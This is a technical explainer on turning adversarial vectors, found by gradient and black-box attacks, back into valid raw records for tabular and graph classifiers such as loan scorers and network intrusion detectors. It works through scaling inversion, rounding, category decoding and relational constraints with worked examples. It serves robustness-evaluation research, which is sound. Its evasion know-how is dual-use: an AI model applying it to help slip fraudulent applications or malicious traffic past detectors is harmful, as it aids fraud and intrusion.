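# Turning adversarial embeddings back into valid inputs for tabular and graph models

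## Why an adversarial vector is not yet an input

An adversarial example is an input altered, usually slightly, so that a machine-learning model gives a wrong answer. Both tabular and graph models are vulnerable to such inputs. A tabular model works on rows of named fields, such as loan applications or summaries of network traffic. A graph model works on items (nodes) and the links between them (edges), such as scientific papers and their citations. Both calculate with lists of numbers, called vectors, and many attacks search directly for a vector that causes an error. But a deployed system accepts inputs such as an age in whole years, a category from a menu or the text of an abstract. An attacker who has found a damaging vector still needs a record that produces it, and sometimes no such record exists.

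### From a loan application to a prediction

In an invented loan application, the applicant is 34 years old and employed, earns 42,000 euros a year, and owes 90,000 on a mortgage and 4,000 on credit cards, for a total debt of 94,000. This is the raw record, meaning the input as the deployed system receives it, with named fields, units, types and permitted values.

A neural network needs numeric inputs, so a fixed preprocessing step first turns the record into an encoded vector. Numeric fields are often min-max scaled, which means subtracting the smallest value in the training data and dividing by the range. If ages run from 18 to 78, an age of 34 becomes (34 − 18)/60, or about 0.267. A category becomes a one-hot block, with one coordinate for each permitted value. If the permitted values are employed, self-employed and unemployed, in that order, an employed applicant's block is (1, 0, 0).

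The network multiplies the encoded vector by learned weights, applies a non-linear function, and repeats this over several layers. The intermediate results are embeddings, which are vectors in a learned space whose coordinates need not correspond to individual fields. The last layer converts the final embedding into one score per class, and the class with the highest score is the prediction, here "will repay" or "will default".

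A gradient attack keeps the model's weights fixed and computes how the loss, a number that grows as the prediction gets worse, changes with each coordinate of the encoded vector (or of an embedding further along). It then moves the coordinates in the direction that increases the loss. This calculation does not take into account original units such as years or euros. If the attack may move each coordinate by up to 0.03, the age can go to 0.297, which scales back to 35.8 years, but the form takes whole years and the applicant cannot change a date of birth. The employment block can become (0.97, 0.03, 0.03), which does not match any status on the menu, and the two debts can rise while their total falls.

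Real attacks can produce values much further from valid than this. *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models* (2026) tests HopSkipJumpAttack, which needs only the model's predicted labels. The coordinates of a categorical field called State should add up to 1 in every record, but without constraints the attack produced values in that field as high as 247,739. A constrained variant produced records that followed the table's rules, and across the methods tested, the constraint step added little to the running time.

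Recent work on network intrusion detection often stops at the encoded vector. *Controllability-Aware Adversarial Examples Against LLM-Based Network Traffic Classifiers* (2026) restricts the attack to features that an attacker can control, but lets packet counts take fractional values and does not keep byte totals consistent with mean packet lengths. It states that its results are not equivalent to replaying real traffic. *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (2026) applies five attacks with no validity check and notes that some of the resulting records could not come from a real network flow. *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) lets the attacker change every feature retained in the experiment, and leaves limits on mutability, type, range and cross-feature consistency to future work. The attack success rate in experiments like these is the share of attacked vectors that the model misclassifies.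 It does not measure how many of those vectors correspond to something an attacker could submit.

### How the basic attacks search

All of these are evasion attacks, in which the attacker alters an input to a model that has already been trained. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017) write the task as a constrained minimisation in *Evasion Attacks against Machine Learning at Test Time*. Let g(x) be the classifier's score for "malicious" and x⁰ the original sample. The attacker looks for the x that minimises g(x) while keeping the distance d(x, x⁰) below a limit. The attacker aims for a confident mistake because a slight shift of the threshold could let a defender catch a sample that barely crosses the decision boundary.

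How the attacker searches depends on access. A white-box attacker knows the model's architecture, parameters and training data, and can compute gradients directly. A black-box attacker can only observe outputs. They can query the model many times, or they can train a surrogate model on similar data, attack that, and rely on transfer, the tendency of examples that fool one model to fool others. Biggio and colleagues tested both kinds of attacker against a detector of malicious PDF files. With full knowledge, adding 5 to 10 keywords was almost always enough to get past a linear classifier. Attacks that used a surrogate trained on 100 files labeled by the target model succeeded almost as often.

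In *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning*, Dyrmishi, Djilani and colleagues (2025) counted 61 distinct attacks in 53 papers and classed 32 as black-box, 23 as white-box and 6 as something in between. A black-box attack does not necessarily produce valid inputs, because the term describes only what the attacker knows about the model. HopSkipJumpAttack, for example, needs no gradients or weights, yet it produced the State value of 247,739.

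The usual limits on distance come from three measures of the perturbation δ, the difference between the altered vector and the original. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, define them as follows:

- L0 is the number of coordinates that change.
- L2 is the ordinary Euclidean length of δ, the square root of the sum of the squared changes.
- L∞ is the largest change to any single coordinate.

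They add that none of these distances perfectly measures what people perceive, even for images. The distances suit tabular data even less. If incomes run from 0 to 200,000 euros and ages span 60 years, an L∞ limit of 0.03 allows income to shift by 6,000 euros and age by 1.8 years at the same time. The same limit rules out any change of employment status, because moving from (1, 0, 0) to (0, 1, 0) changes two coordinates by 1. It allows only small changes to those coordinates, which produce fractional values that don't represent any status.

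The simplest gradient attack is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) introduced in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. It takes one step:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

Here J is the loss, θ the model's parameters, y the true label and ε the L∞ limit. Every coordinate with a non-zero gradient moves by exactly ε in the direction that raises the loss. They explain that such a crude step works because small changes add up. In a linear model with n weights of average size m, the output can shift by ε·m·n, which grows with the number of inputs even though no single input moves by more than ε.

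Projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) studied in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, repeats smaller steps of size α and pulls the result back into an allowed set after each one:

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π(xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, xᵗ, y)))

L is again the loss, and Π is the projection onto the allowed set, typically all points within ε of the original. A plain L∞ limit includes none of a table's rules, although the projection is an obvious place to enforce them.

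The Carlini and Wagner attack looks for the smallest change δ that succeeds by minimising ‖δ‖ + c·f(x + δ) while keeping every coordinate of x + δ between 0 and 1. The function f is the gap between the highest score of any other class and the score of the class the attacker wants, and it drops to zero once the wanted class has the highest score. A search over the constant c finds the smallest value for which the attack still succeeds. *Boundary on the Table* (2025) states a similar problem for structured data and adds the condition that x + δ must lie in the set of valid records. To apply this condition, someone still has to specify that set and find a way to search inside it.

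A typical layer of a graph neural network averages each node's vector with those of its neighbours, multiplies the result by learned weights and applies a non-linear function. After two such layers, a node's embedding depends on the features of nodes up to two edges away. An attacker who wants the model to misclassify one paper in a citation network can therefore leave that paper unchanged and alter another that cites it, or add a new node (node injection). In both cases, the gradient gives a change to a node's feature vector. If that vector was computed from an abstract, the attacker still has to write an abstract that produces the changed vector.

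### The inverse feature-mapping problem

*Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Pierazzi, Pendlebury et al., 2019) describes this difficulty in general terms. The problem space Z is the set of real objects, and the feature space X is the set of vectors. A feature map φ turns each object z into a vector x = φ(z). The paper's definition of φ also covers latent maps, whose features are values computed inside a network, so it applies to both encoded vectors and embeddings. An attack in X produces a target vector x + δ*, and the attacker then needs a preimage of that target, which is an object z′ in Z with φ(z′) = x + δ*.

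The map φ from objects to vectors is usually neither injective nor surjective. Because it is not injective, a target vector can have many preimages. For example, if preprocessing rounds income to the nearest thousand, two applicants who differ only in earning 42,100 and 42,300 euros get the same vector. Because φ is not surjective, some vectors correspond to no object, such as one with an age of 35.8 when the form accepts only whole years. *Adversarial Attacks against Binary Similarity Systems* (Capozzi, D'Elia and colleagues, 2023) describes the same problem for compiled programs, where an attacker cannot tell from a feature vector which instructions to change.

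How hard it is to turn an adversarial vector back into an input depends on φ. It is easy when φ has an inverse, a case that Pierazzi and colleagues leave implicit. For example, if a field holds a temperature between −20 and 60 degrees, to any precision, and the preprocessing only scales it to between 0 and 1, then a target of 0.45 corresponds to −20 + 0.45 × 80 = 16 degrees, and no search is needed. Images are close to this case. Carlini and Wagner multiplied each coordinate by 255 and rounded to the nearest whole pixel value. Where rounding weakened the attack, they changed one pixel value at a time until it worked again, and this repair never failed. Methods developed for images could therefore treat the inverse as a minor detail.

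A map can also be differentiable without having an inverse. Suppose a graph layer averages one numeric feature over three nodes with values 2, 4 and 9, giving 5, and the attacker needs 6. The values 5, 4 and 9 would work, and so would 2, 7 and 9, so the average does not determine the inputs. But the derivative of the average with respect to each value is 1/3, so an attacker who controls only the first node can calculate that its value must rise by 3. This is ordinary backpropagation, continued one stage further towards the input. It works only where the stages are smooth. If the feature is a whole number of citations, or a word, the gradient gives a direction, and the attacker has to find a nearby permitted value by other means.

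The hardest maps are neither invertible nor differentiable. For example, a node's features might record which words from a fixed vocabulary occur in its abstract, with 1 for present and 0 for absent. Word order is lost, so many texts share the same vector and the map can't be inverted. No text produces an entry of 0.4, and an abstract can't be edited by an infinitesimal amount, so the map can't be differentiated either. The attacker has to edit the text, recompute φ, and keep the versions that land closest to the target or do the most damage. Gradients can still guide the choice of edits. Biggio and colleagues suggest picking the feasible neighbour of the current point whose change aligns best with the gradient. Other attackers mutate the object more or less at random and learn from the results, or train a decoder to produce records or text from an embedding.

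Tables usually mix these cases. In the loan application, income is close to invertible, employment status must be one of a fixed set of categories, and total debt is determined by its two parts.

Pierazzi and colleagues prove two results relating attacks in feature space to attacks on real objects. The first is that a successful attack on real objects exists only if one exists in feature space under the limits that the real constraints imply. A proof that no harmful vector exists within those limits would therefore rule out attacks on the deployed system too. A failed search is weaker evidence, since a better search might succeed. The second is that a successful attack in feature space guarantees one on real objects if the attacker also knows how to make every permitted feature change in a real object, which is roughly true of pixels and rarely true of software. Without that knowledge, finding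 a harmful vector does not establish that a real attack exists.

### What the finished record has to satisfy

In their formulation, the attacker searches for a sequence T of edits to the object z, and the classifier scores φ(T(z)), the vector recomputed from the edited object. That vector can differ from the target because making an edit work may force changes in other features, called side-effect features. If the target was chosen for maximum confidence, these changes can lower the classifier's confidence but cannot raise it.

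Four types of constraint apply to T. The first, available transformations, is the set of edits the attacker can make. In the PDF experiment, adding keywords was easy but removing them risked corrupting the file, so Biggio and colleagues only let the keyword counts rise. Similarly, a loan applicant can open another card account but cannot become younger. The second, preserved semantics, requires the object to keep the function the attacker needs. Malware must still do its damage, and a fraudulent application must still get the fraudster the loan. Pierazzi and colleagues define this through a suite of automated tests that both the original and the altered object must pass.

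Plausibility means that a human analyst who looks at the object would take it for genuine. This is hard to check automatically, and earlier researchers often asked domain experts to judge it. Robustness to preprocessing means that the change survives any non-learned processing before the model. For example, image compression can erase faint pixel changes, and a lender's software that recalculates total debt from its parts would erase any perturbation of the total.

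These requirements are demanding, but they do not make models safe. Pierazzi and colleagues met them for Android malware by transplanting working code from harmless apps into malicious ones. On a dataset of 170,000 apps, they evaded both a well-known malware classifier and a hardened version of it, taking a few minutes on average to produce an evasive app.

For tables and graphs, the word "realistic" often covers three properties that are useful to distinguish. A record is valid if it meets the type, range, category, immutability and relational rules that apply to it. It is imperceptible if it is close enough to the original, by a stated measure, to avoid notice. It is realistic if it is valid and plausible as a record from the same population.

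Suppose the 34-year-old applicant's form now gives the status as unemployed and the yearly income as 195,000 euros, with the debts unchanged. The record is valid because each value is permitted, the total debt matches its parts, and nothing immutable has changed, but a loan officer would still question the source of the income. Changing only the total debt on the original form, from 94,000 to 94,001 euros, would be negligible under almost any distance measure and no reader would notice it, but the record would be invalid because the parts still add up to 94,000.

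With images, a single small limit on pixel changes tends to ensure all of these properties at once, which may be why the terms are easily confused. Dyrmishi and colleagues give an example where this fails for tabular data. Changing "employed" to "unemployed" alters one field, the smallest possible change by a count of fields, and yields a permissible record. But the new record describes a riskier borrower, so a model that now refuses the loan may be right. Judging by the titles and abstracts of the 53 papers they reviewed, they found that 23 addressed whether adversarial records are feasible and one explicitly examined whether they are plausible.

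## Undoing scaling and encoding: ranges, whole numbers and categories

A table's preprocessing usually consists of fixed formulas, and anyone who knows them can invert them. When the result is an invalid value, such as 2.85 bank accounts, the attacker has to pick a valid value nearby, and whether the attack still works often depends on that choice.

### Inverse scaling

Four kinds of scaling are common. In the table below, x is the raw value and s is the encoded value. The field's lower and upper limits are l and u, its mean and standard deviation in the training data are μ and σ, and F(x) is the share of training records with a value of x or less. The last column uses the example of an applicant who earns 40,000 euros and an attacker with an L∞ budget ε of 0.015.

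| Scaling | Encoded value | Inverse | Incomes within the budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Min-max, limits 0 and 200,000 | s = (x − l)/(u − l) | x = l + s(u − l) | 37,000 to 43,000 |
| Standardisation, σ = 30,000 | s = (x − μ)/σ | x = μ + sσ | 39,550 to 40,450 |
| Logarithm | s = ln(1 + x) | x = eˢ − 1 | about 39,400 to 40,600 |
| Quantile | s = F(x) | x = F⁻¹(s) | depends on how many people earn similar amounts |

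The same budget of ε = 0.015 allows a change of 3,000 euros under min-max scaling but 450 under standardisation, so two studies that both use it may be testing very different attackers. The allowed change also depends on the target interval for min-max scaling. *sklearn.preprocessing.MinMaxScaler*, from the widely used Python library scikit-learn, can scale values to an interval other than 0 to 1. If the interval runs from −1 to 1, the allowed change falls to 1,500 euros.

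Under each of these two linear scalings, the largest allowed change in income is the same number of euros for every applicant. Under the logarithm, it is about 1.5% of income, which is 600 euros for someone on 40,000 and 2,300 for someone on 150,000. If the pipeline then applies min-max scaling to the logarithm, the allowed change is much larger. For incomes up to 200,000 euros, ln(1 + x) ranges from 0 to about 12.2, so a budget of 0.015 after scaling equals 0.18 log units, and an income of 40,000 can change to anything between about 33,300 and 48,000.

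For any increasing transform T and perturbation budget ε, the reachable raw values run from T⁻¹(T(x) − ε) to T⁻¹(T(x) + ε). When ε is small, this range is roughly x ± ε/T′(x), so the same budget allows the largest raw changes where T is flattest.

Quantile scaling shows this most clearly, because the budget ε is then a share of the population. Suppose 1.5% of applicants earn between 40,000 and 40,600 euros, while the top 1.5% earn between 150,000 and 200,000. An ε of 0.015 then lets an applicant earning 40,000 add 600 euros and one earning 150,000 add 50,000. The transform also leaves gaps where many applicants share a value. If a fifth of them report zero income, no amount has a rank strictly between 0 and 0.2, so an attack that produces 0.1 matches no income.

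Scaling can also lose information. scikit-learn's *QuantileTransformer* maps values outside the training range to the nearest end of the output range. If incomes of 250,000 and 900,000 euros both exceed the training maximum, they get the same encoded value, and the inverse returns that maximum for both.

### Limits and clipping

Every field also needs a range constraint, a lower and an upper limit. Many experiments use the smallest and largest values in the training data, which min-max scaling turns into 0 and 1. The deployed system may accept values outside these limits, since they come from a sample. An example in scikit-learn's documentation fits the scaler to a column that runs from −1 to 1 and then gives it the value 2, which it encodes as 1.5 without raising an error. Restricting an attack to encoded values between 0 and 1 would exclude that input. Limits taken from the training data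 can also be too wide. One typing error that records an age of 190 puts 150 within the limits, and it stretches the scale so that the same ε covers more years.

Using the 1st and 99th percentiles of each field as limits deals with the typing error, but it also rules out genuine records. Each field's limits exclude 2% of records, so with 50 independent fields only about 36% of genuine records (0.98⁵⁰) fall inside all the limits. Many original records would then break the limits before the attack begins, and forcing them inside would change fields that the attacker never touched. A simple remedy is to widen each limit where necessary to include the record's original value.

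A value is valid if it follows the system's own rules. *Realistic Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data Using Generative Models*, a blog post about research at the University of Luxembourg, gives the example of age, which must be a whole number from 0 to 120. It also describes an attacker changing the amount of a card transaction from 500 to 999,999,999, which the database accepts but an auditor would notice at once. Percentiles can serve as a separate check for such values.

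Some pipelines apply limits learned in training to later inputs. The *outlier_handler* module in OpenSTEF, an open-source energy forecasting package, learns limits for selected features. When a later value falls outside them, the module either moves it to the limit or replaces it with a missing value. If an attacker submits an extreme number, the model therefore receives the limit or a missing value instead. scikit-learn's min-max scaler can optionally clip values to its limits too, but according to its documentation, the inverse may then fail to restore the original data.

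Clipping replaces a value below the lower limit l with l and a value above the upper limit u with u, and leaves other values unchanged. This projects the vector onto a box. The squared distance between a vector v and a candidate z is the sum of (vᵢ − zᵢ)² over the fields. If each zᵢ is constrained only by its own limits, we can minimise each term separately by choosing the permitted value closest to vᵢ, which is the value clipping returns. Clipping also keeps an immutable feature fixed if both limits are set to its original value.

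If every field of the original record is within its allowed range, clipping never moves a field further from its original value, so it can't push the perturbation over the attacker's budget. It can still undo the attack, because the change it removes may be the one that fooled the model.

But per-feature limits don't restrict which values occur together. An 18-year-old with ten accounts and an income of 200,000 euros passes every check, even with all three values at their limits. Clipped records can also be strictly impossible. Simonetto (2024), in *Enhancing Machine Learning Robustness for Critical Industrial Systems*, a thesis written with the bank BGL BNP Paribas, gives the example of features that summarise a customer's transaction history. A customer's smallest transaction can't exceed their average one, but a clipped record may break this rule with both figures well within their own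 limits. Simonetto writes that attacks usually consider only per-feature limits. Relations between fields need a separate repair, such as the one the CAPGD attack adds to its search.

### Whole numbers

An invented lender scores applications with a linear model on three min-max-scaled fields: age (18 to 90), number of open accounts (0 to 10) and income (0 to 200,000 euros). The weights are 0.5, −2 and 1.5, the constant term is 0.15, and the lender approves any score above 0. Age counts as changeable here only to give the example another field to round. An applicant aged 35 with three accounts and an income of 40,000 scores

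0.5 × 17/72 − 2 × 3/10 + 1.5 × 40,000/200,000 + 0.15 = −0.032

and the lender refuses. With ε = 0.015, the attacker moves every field in its favourable direction, which adds 0.015 × (0.5 + 2 + 1.5) = 0.06 and brings the score to 0.028. That would be an approval. Inverse scaling turns the vector into an age of 36.08, 2.85 accounts and 43,000 euros. Rounding to the nearest whole numbers gives (36, 3, 43,000), which scores −0.0025, and the lender refuses again. Nearly all of the loss comes from the accounts. Restoring 0.15 of an account costs 0.03, and dropping 0.08 of a year costs less than 0.001.

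For a linear model there is a simple bound on this loss. Nearest rounding moves a raw value by at most 1/2, which moves the scaled value by at most 1/(2(uᵢ − lᵢ)) and the score by at most |wᵢ| times that. In the worst case every error points the same way, so

|change in score| ≤ Σ |wᵢ| / (2(uᵢ − lᵢ)),

where the sum runs over the whole-number fields. For the lender, age contributes 0.0035, accounts 0.1 and income almost nothing, for a total of about 0.1035. An encoded attack that reaches a score above 0.1035 is certain to survive rounding. One that reaches only 0.028 may or may not. The bound also shows where to look for trouble, which is in fields with few steps and large weights.

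Rounding the same vector differently does produce approvals, at a price:

| Age, accounts, income | Score | Largest change to a scaled field |
|---|---|---|
| 36, 3, 43,000 | −0.0025 | 0.015 |
| 37, 3, 43,000 | 0.0044 | 0.028 |
| 36, 2, 43,000 | 0.1975 | 0.1 |
| 37, 2, 43,000 | 0.2044 | 0.1 |

All three approvals break the budget of 0.015. Rounding differently wouldn't help, because within that budget age can rise by at most one whole year, the number of accounts can't change, and income can't exceed 43,000, so the best permitted record is the one in the first row. A budget of 0.008 is enough to flip the decision on encoded vectors, but the smallest budget that works with whole numbers is about 0.0167, which allows an age of 36 and an income of 43,334. The search over vectors therefore underestimates the smallest harmful change by about half.

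An attack can't change a whole-number field if ε(u − l) is below 1/2, because rounding to the nearest whole number always restores the original value. With ε = 0.015, this applies to every whole-number field with a range of 33 or less, which in many tables includes counts of accounts, children, late payments and previous loans.

An attacker can also round in the direction that helps the attack, up where the loss rises with the feature and down where it falls. For a linear model, this never lowers the attacker's score. In the example, it produces the last row of the table, which is comfortably approved but changes one field by more than six times the budget. Rounding back towards the original value always stays within the budget but may make the attack fail.

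Most measurements of these rounding choices come from images, where stored pixel values must also be whole numbers. In *DMS*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested seven attacks on CIFAR-100, a dataset of small photographs. With values rounded to the nearest integer, the Carlini and Wagner attack fooled the Inception-v3 classifier on only 24.08% of images. Its success rate was 88.64% with values always rounded down, 87.80% with values always rounded up, and 99.16% with values rounded in the gradient's direction. On two other classifiers, the attack succeeded about 73% of the time with nearest rounding.

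Although nearest rounding is the most accurate method, it did much worse than crude truncation, probably because this attack changes many pixels by less than half a step and nearest rounding returns all of those to their original values. Truncation turns even a slight decrease into a full step down, so part of the perturbation survives in exaggerated form.

The other six attacks still fooled Inception-v3 on 85% to 99% of images after nearest rounding. *TabAttackBench* (He, Ouyang and colleagues, 2025) helps to explain the gap. Unbounded attacks such as Carlini and Wagner's look for the smallest change that succeeds, so they tend to stop just past the decision boundary. Bounded attacks such as PGD increase the loss as much as the budget allows, which usually leaves some margin for rounding error. Carlini and Wagner similarly found that rounding rarely matters when FGSM changes pixels by 10%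 of their range, but that they couldn't ignore it for their own attack's much smaller changes.

Images are also the easier case. One step of an 8-bit pixel is 1/255 of its range, or about 0.004, while one bank account in the example is 0.1, about 25 times coarser. Rounding a pixel the wrong way therefore adds little distance, but rounding the number of accounts in the attack's favour adds several times the budget.

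An option between a blanket rule and a full search is to choose separately whether to round each value up or down. *Adversarial Images through Stega Glasses (2020)* treats the conversion to whole pixel values as an optimisation over combinations of these choices. With two options for each of n pixels, there are 2ⁿ possible images, far too many to try. Many tables, though, have few enough fields for brute force. A record with 20 whole-number fields has about a million possible roundings, and a program can check each one against the budget and the model.

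### Rounding inside the search

The attacks described so far round only once, at the end of the search. *Walking on the Edge* (Zhang, Avrithis and colleagues, 2019) compared this with rounding after every step, using its own attack on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. Every variant fooled the classifier on practically every image, but rounding at every step changed the images less. After 100 steps, the average L2 distance from the original was 0.32, compared with 1.43 when rounding only at the end. The distance fell to 0.28 when the attack also adjusted the length of each step to anticipate the rounding. Frequent rounding works better because later steps can correct errors from earlier rounding.

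Rounding at each step works well only with enough steps, though. Zhang and colleagues also tested DDN, an earlier attack that rounds as it goes. With 20 steps and no whole-number requirement, DDN found a successful example within an L2 distance of 1 for 95% of images. With the requirement, this fell to 5%, although DDN still fooled the classifier on 99% of images when distance was not limited. With 100 steps, the success rates within a distance of 1 were 99% without the requirement and 97% with it. Reporting only success at any distance would have hidden the effect of rounding, which was to increase the distance.

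They also found that, for a photograph of the size they used, rounding usually erases an update with an L2 length below about 0.1, so the attack wastes a step. In a table, rounding can erase every update. Suppose PGD moves each scaled field by 0.01 per step for ten steps. Together, the steps would remove one of the applicant's three accounts, but each step removes only a tenth of an account. If the program rounds after every step, the count returns to three each time.

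Zhang and colleagues lengthen updates that rounding would otherwise erase. Another common solution is to keep two copies of the record. The model takes the rounded copy as input, and the attack applies the resulting gradient to the unrounded one, where small steps can accumulate. The attacker has to skip the rounding operation when computing the gradient, because the derivative of rounding is zero almost everywhere.

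### Categories

Switching from one category to another changes two coordinates of a one-hot block by 1 each, so the L2 distance is always √(1 + 1) = √2, or about 1.414, regardless of which categories are involved or how many the field has. For example, changing employed to self-employed gives the same distance as changing employed to unemployed.

Numeric fields can fool a model with far smaller changes than a category swap requires. *Crafting Imperceptible On-Manifold Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data (2025)* argues that a single L2 budget must therefore either severely restrict category changes or allow disproportionately large changes to numeric fields. For example, a budget of √2 is just enough for one category swap, but it also lets two min-max-scaled numbers move across their full ranges. *Constrained Adaptive Attack* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) uses an L2 budget of 0.5 on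 all four of its datasets, which is too small for any swap if one-hot coordinates count towards the distance at full size.

Gradient attacks mostly leave categories unchanged. *Investigating Imperceptibility of Adversarial Attacks on Tabular Data (2024)* ran FGSM, PGD, Carlini and Wagner's attack and DeepFool, which steps towards the nearest decision boundary, on three datasets with both numeric and categorical fields. All four attacks changed mainly the numeric fields and changed the categories little or not at all. *Imperceptible Adversarial Attacks on Tabular Data (2019)*, which introduced the attack LowProFool, also reports that gradient methods are limited on discrete features. A model can therefore look robust to category changes simply because the attack made none.

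The usual way to decode a one-hot block is argmax, which sets the largest entry to 1 and the others to 0. This picks the closest valid block, since the squared distance from a vector v to the block for category k is ‖v‖² + 1 − 2vₖ, which is smallest where vₖ is largest. If every coordinate moves by less than 0.5, the original category keeps the largest entry and decoding erases the perturbation. The perturbation needs an L2 norm of at least about 0.707, half the distance between two valid blocks, before the category can change. When it does change, the decoded block moves the full distance of about 1.414.

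Argmax picks the largest entry, regardless of how the swap affects the model. An attacker with gradients can do better by estimating that effect. If the loss has gradient (−0.2, 0.1, 0.5) on the block for an employed applicant, switching to self-employed should raise the loss by about 0.1 − (−0.2) = 0.3 and switching to unemployed by about 0.7. These estimates use the slope at one point to predict the effect of a large jump, so the attacker should check the most promising swaps by running them through the model. If there are only a handful of categories, it is easier to try them all.

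Other attacks enforce the one-hot rule during the search. According to Dyrmishi and colleagues, Nobi and colleagues adapted the Carlini and Wagner attack to tables that mix numbers and categories. The adapted attack enforces both the permitted ranges and the consistency of one-hot blocks.

Some pipelines store categories as integer codes, such as 0 for employed, 1 for self-employed and 2 for unemployed. Rounding then always yields a permitted code, but if the categories have no natural order, the order and spacing of the codes are arbitrary. An attack that moves from 0 towards 2 but stops at 1.4 decodes to self-employed, even though it was heading for unemployed. Spacing also affects which changes are allowed. If occupations are coded alphabetically from 0 to 100 and scaled to between 0 and 1, neighbouring codes are 0.01 apart. A perturbation budget of 0.015 then allows a swap between alphabetical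 neighbours and rules out nearly all others. Integer codes make sense for categories with a real order, such as levels of education, though even there the steps may not be equal.

**Embedding tables.** Many neural networks for tabular data learn a table with one vector per category. An attack can perturb a record's category vector and then decode it to the category with the nearest vector in the table. Suppose employed has the vector (0, 0), self-employed (0.2, 0.1) and unemployed (1, 1). A perturbed vector of (0.15, 0.05) lies 0.16 from employed and 0.07 from self-employed, so it decodes to self-employed. Unlike in one-hot encoding, the distances between categories vary, so an attack can make some swaps with a smaller budget than others. But categories with similar vectors tend to have similar effects on the prediction, so the swaps that need the smallest budget may also change the prediction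 least.

The lookup guarantees that each category comes from the list, but not that the categories fit together or fit the rest of the record. *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness (2022)* makes a related criticism of an earlier attack, which embeds the whole record in a continuous space, runs PGD there and maps the result back. The resulting record isn't guaranteed to be feasible.

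**Relaxed sampling.** The attacker can also search over probabilities. Each category k has an adjustable number zₖ, and a softmax turns these numbers into probabilities. The model receives the probabilities in place of the one-hot block, so the attacker can use gradients to adjust the zₖ. The attacker then samples categories from the probabilities, runs each record through the model, and keeps one that fools it.

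A mixed block such as (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) may fool a neural network even though none of the three actual categories does. This can't happen with a linear model, because the score of a mixture is the weighted average of the scores of its categories, and at least one of them must do as well as the average. That category may not have the largest weight, though, so argmax can still pick one that fails. For other models, the Gumbel-softmax method reduces the risk. It adds random noise to the zₖ and divides the sums by a temperature before applying the softmax. As the temperature falls, the samples approach one-hot blocks, so the search increasingly tests inputs like those the model will receive after decoding.

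**Missing values.** An all-zero one-hot block often stands for a blank or unrecognised category. Clearing a category has an L2 length of 1, while swapping it for another has a length of 1.414, so an attack may clear the category instead of swapping it. The result corresponds to a real input only if the form lets the applicant leave the field empty. *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models* counts every all-zero block as invalid, because the attack methods it tests can't distinguish an omitted field from zeros that the attack itself produced. This is cautious, but it excludes attacks that work by leaving a field blank.

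A small perturbation can turn a numeric code for a missing value into what looks like a real measurement. If a lender records months since the last default and enters 999 for people who never defaulted, the training range runs from 0 to 999, and ε = 0.015 corresponds to about 15 months. Someone who has never defaulted could then move to 985, which would mean they defaulted 82 years ago. Clipping and rounding would both leave that value unchanged. The inverse mapping has to treat 999 as its own category and apply separate limits to the ordinary values.

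### Success before and after decoding

Carlini and Wagner report success only for images they have already rounded. Simonetto and colleagues count an invalid output as a failed attack. If researchers do neither, their published success rate may fall sharply once the vectors are decoded.

*Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models* measures the fall on GeNIS, a network intrusion dataset. The test attacks CatBoost, a model made up of decision trees, using 1,000 records with two numeric fields and two categorical ones (the protocol and the connection state). After the attack, the constrained version rounds the sent-byte count to an integer and applies argmax to each categorical field. The first two rows below give the share of records whose prediction changed. The last two cover 737 records that the model had not originally classed as harmless, and give the share that it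 classed as harmless after the attack.

| Attack and goal | Without constraints | After rounding and argmax |
|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJumpAttack, any other class | 81.8% | 42.9% |
| Boundary Attack, any other class | 68.8% | 9.4% |
| HopSkipJumpAttack, classed as harmless | 100% | 48.3% |
| Boundary Attack, classed as harmless | 100% | 12.21% |

Boundary Attack, which also needs only predicted labels, moves records towards the decision boundary and tends to leave them close to it, so a small correction often undoes the result. The distances fit this explanation. After decoding, the typical distance was 2 for the untargeted Boundary Attack and 4 for HopSkipJumpAttack. A category swap changes two positions in the encoded record, so these distances would correspond to one swap and two swaps respectively. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of rounding from that of argmax, but argmax probably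 accounts for most of the loss, because only one field needed rounding and the unconstrained attacks had put enormous numbers into the category blocks.

In the same experiment, A2PM changed 89.2% of predictions, so the 9.4% isn't evidence that the model is hard to fool. A2PM was built for tables and takes account of how the data are distributed and which categories can occur together. It got 84.53% of the 737 records classed as harmless in under a fifth of a second. Its perturbations weren't tiny, since its settings allowed numeric changes at ratios of up to 0.2 and frequent changes of category. Still, harmful records that met the experiment's rules were plentiful, and the two image-style attacks missed most of them because they applied those rules only after the search.

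## Relations between columns and features computed from other data

Clipping, rounding and argmax each correct one field at a time, so they don't enforce relational constraints, which are rules that tie several fields together. Many models also use derived features, which the system computes from other fields or records. An attacker can't set a derived feature directly and can only change it by changing the data it is computed from.

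### A record that contradicts itself

Suppose the invented loan form also asks how many accounts the applicant has open and how many they have ever opened. An attack on the encoded vector, followed by inverse scaling, clipping and rounding, might produce this:

| Field | Original | After the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Mortgage | 90,000 | 90,000 |
| Card debt | 4,000 | 5,000 |
| Total debt | 94,000 | 92,000 |
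| Open accounts | 3 | 6 |
| Accounts ever opened | 5 | 5 |

Every value is a whole number within its own limits. But the two debts add up to 95,000, and a person who has opened only five accounts cannot have six open.

One way to restore consistency is to add a penalty to the loss. Simonetto and colleagues turn each rule into a function that is zero when the record satisfies the rule and otherwise grows with the size of the violation:

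- a = b becomes |a − b|.
- a ≤ b becomes max(0, a − b).
- "Both A and B" becomes the sum of the two penalties.
- "Either A or B" becomes the smaller of the two.

The record above has a penalty of |92,000 − 95,000| = 3,000 for the total and max(0, 6 − 5) = 1 for the accounts. If the lender offers only 36-month and 60-month loans, a term of 47 months has a penalty of min(11, 13) = 11. Penalties give a gradient attack a direction to follow, but they are only one part of the loss, so a slightly invalid record that causes a large model error can score better than a valid one. Penalties also depend on units. Without rescaling, the euro violation here counts 3,000 times as much as the extra account. Gradient steps also rarely satisfy an equality exactly.

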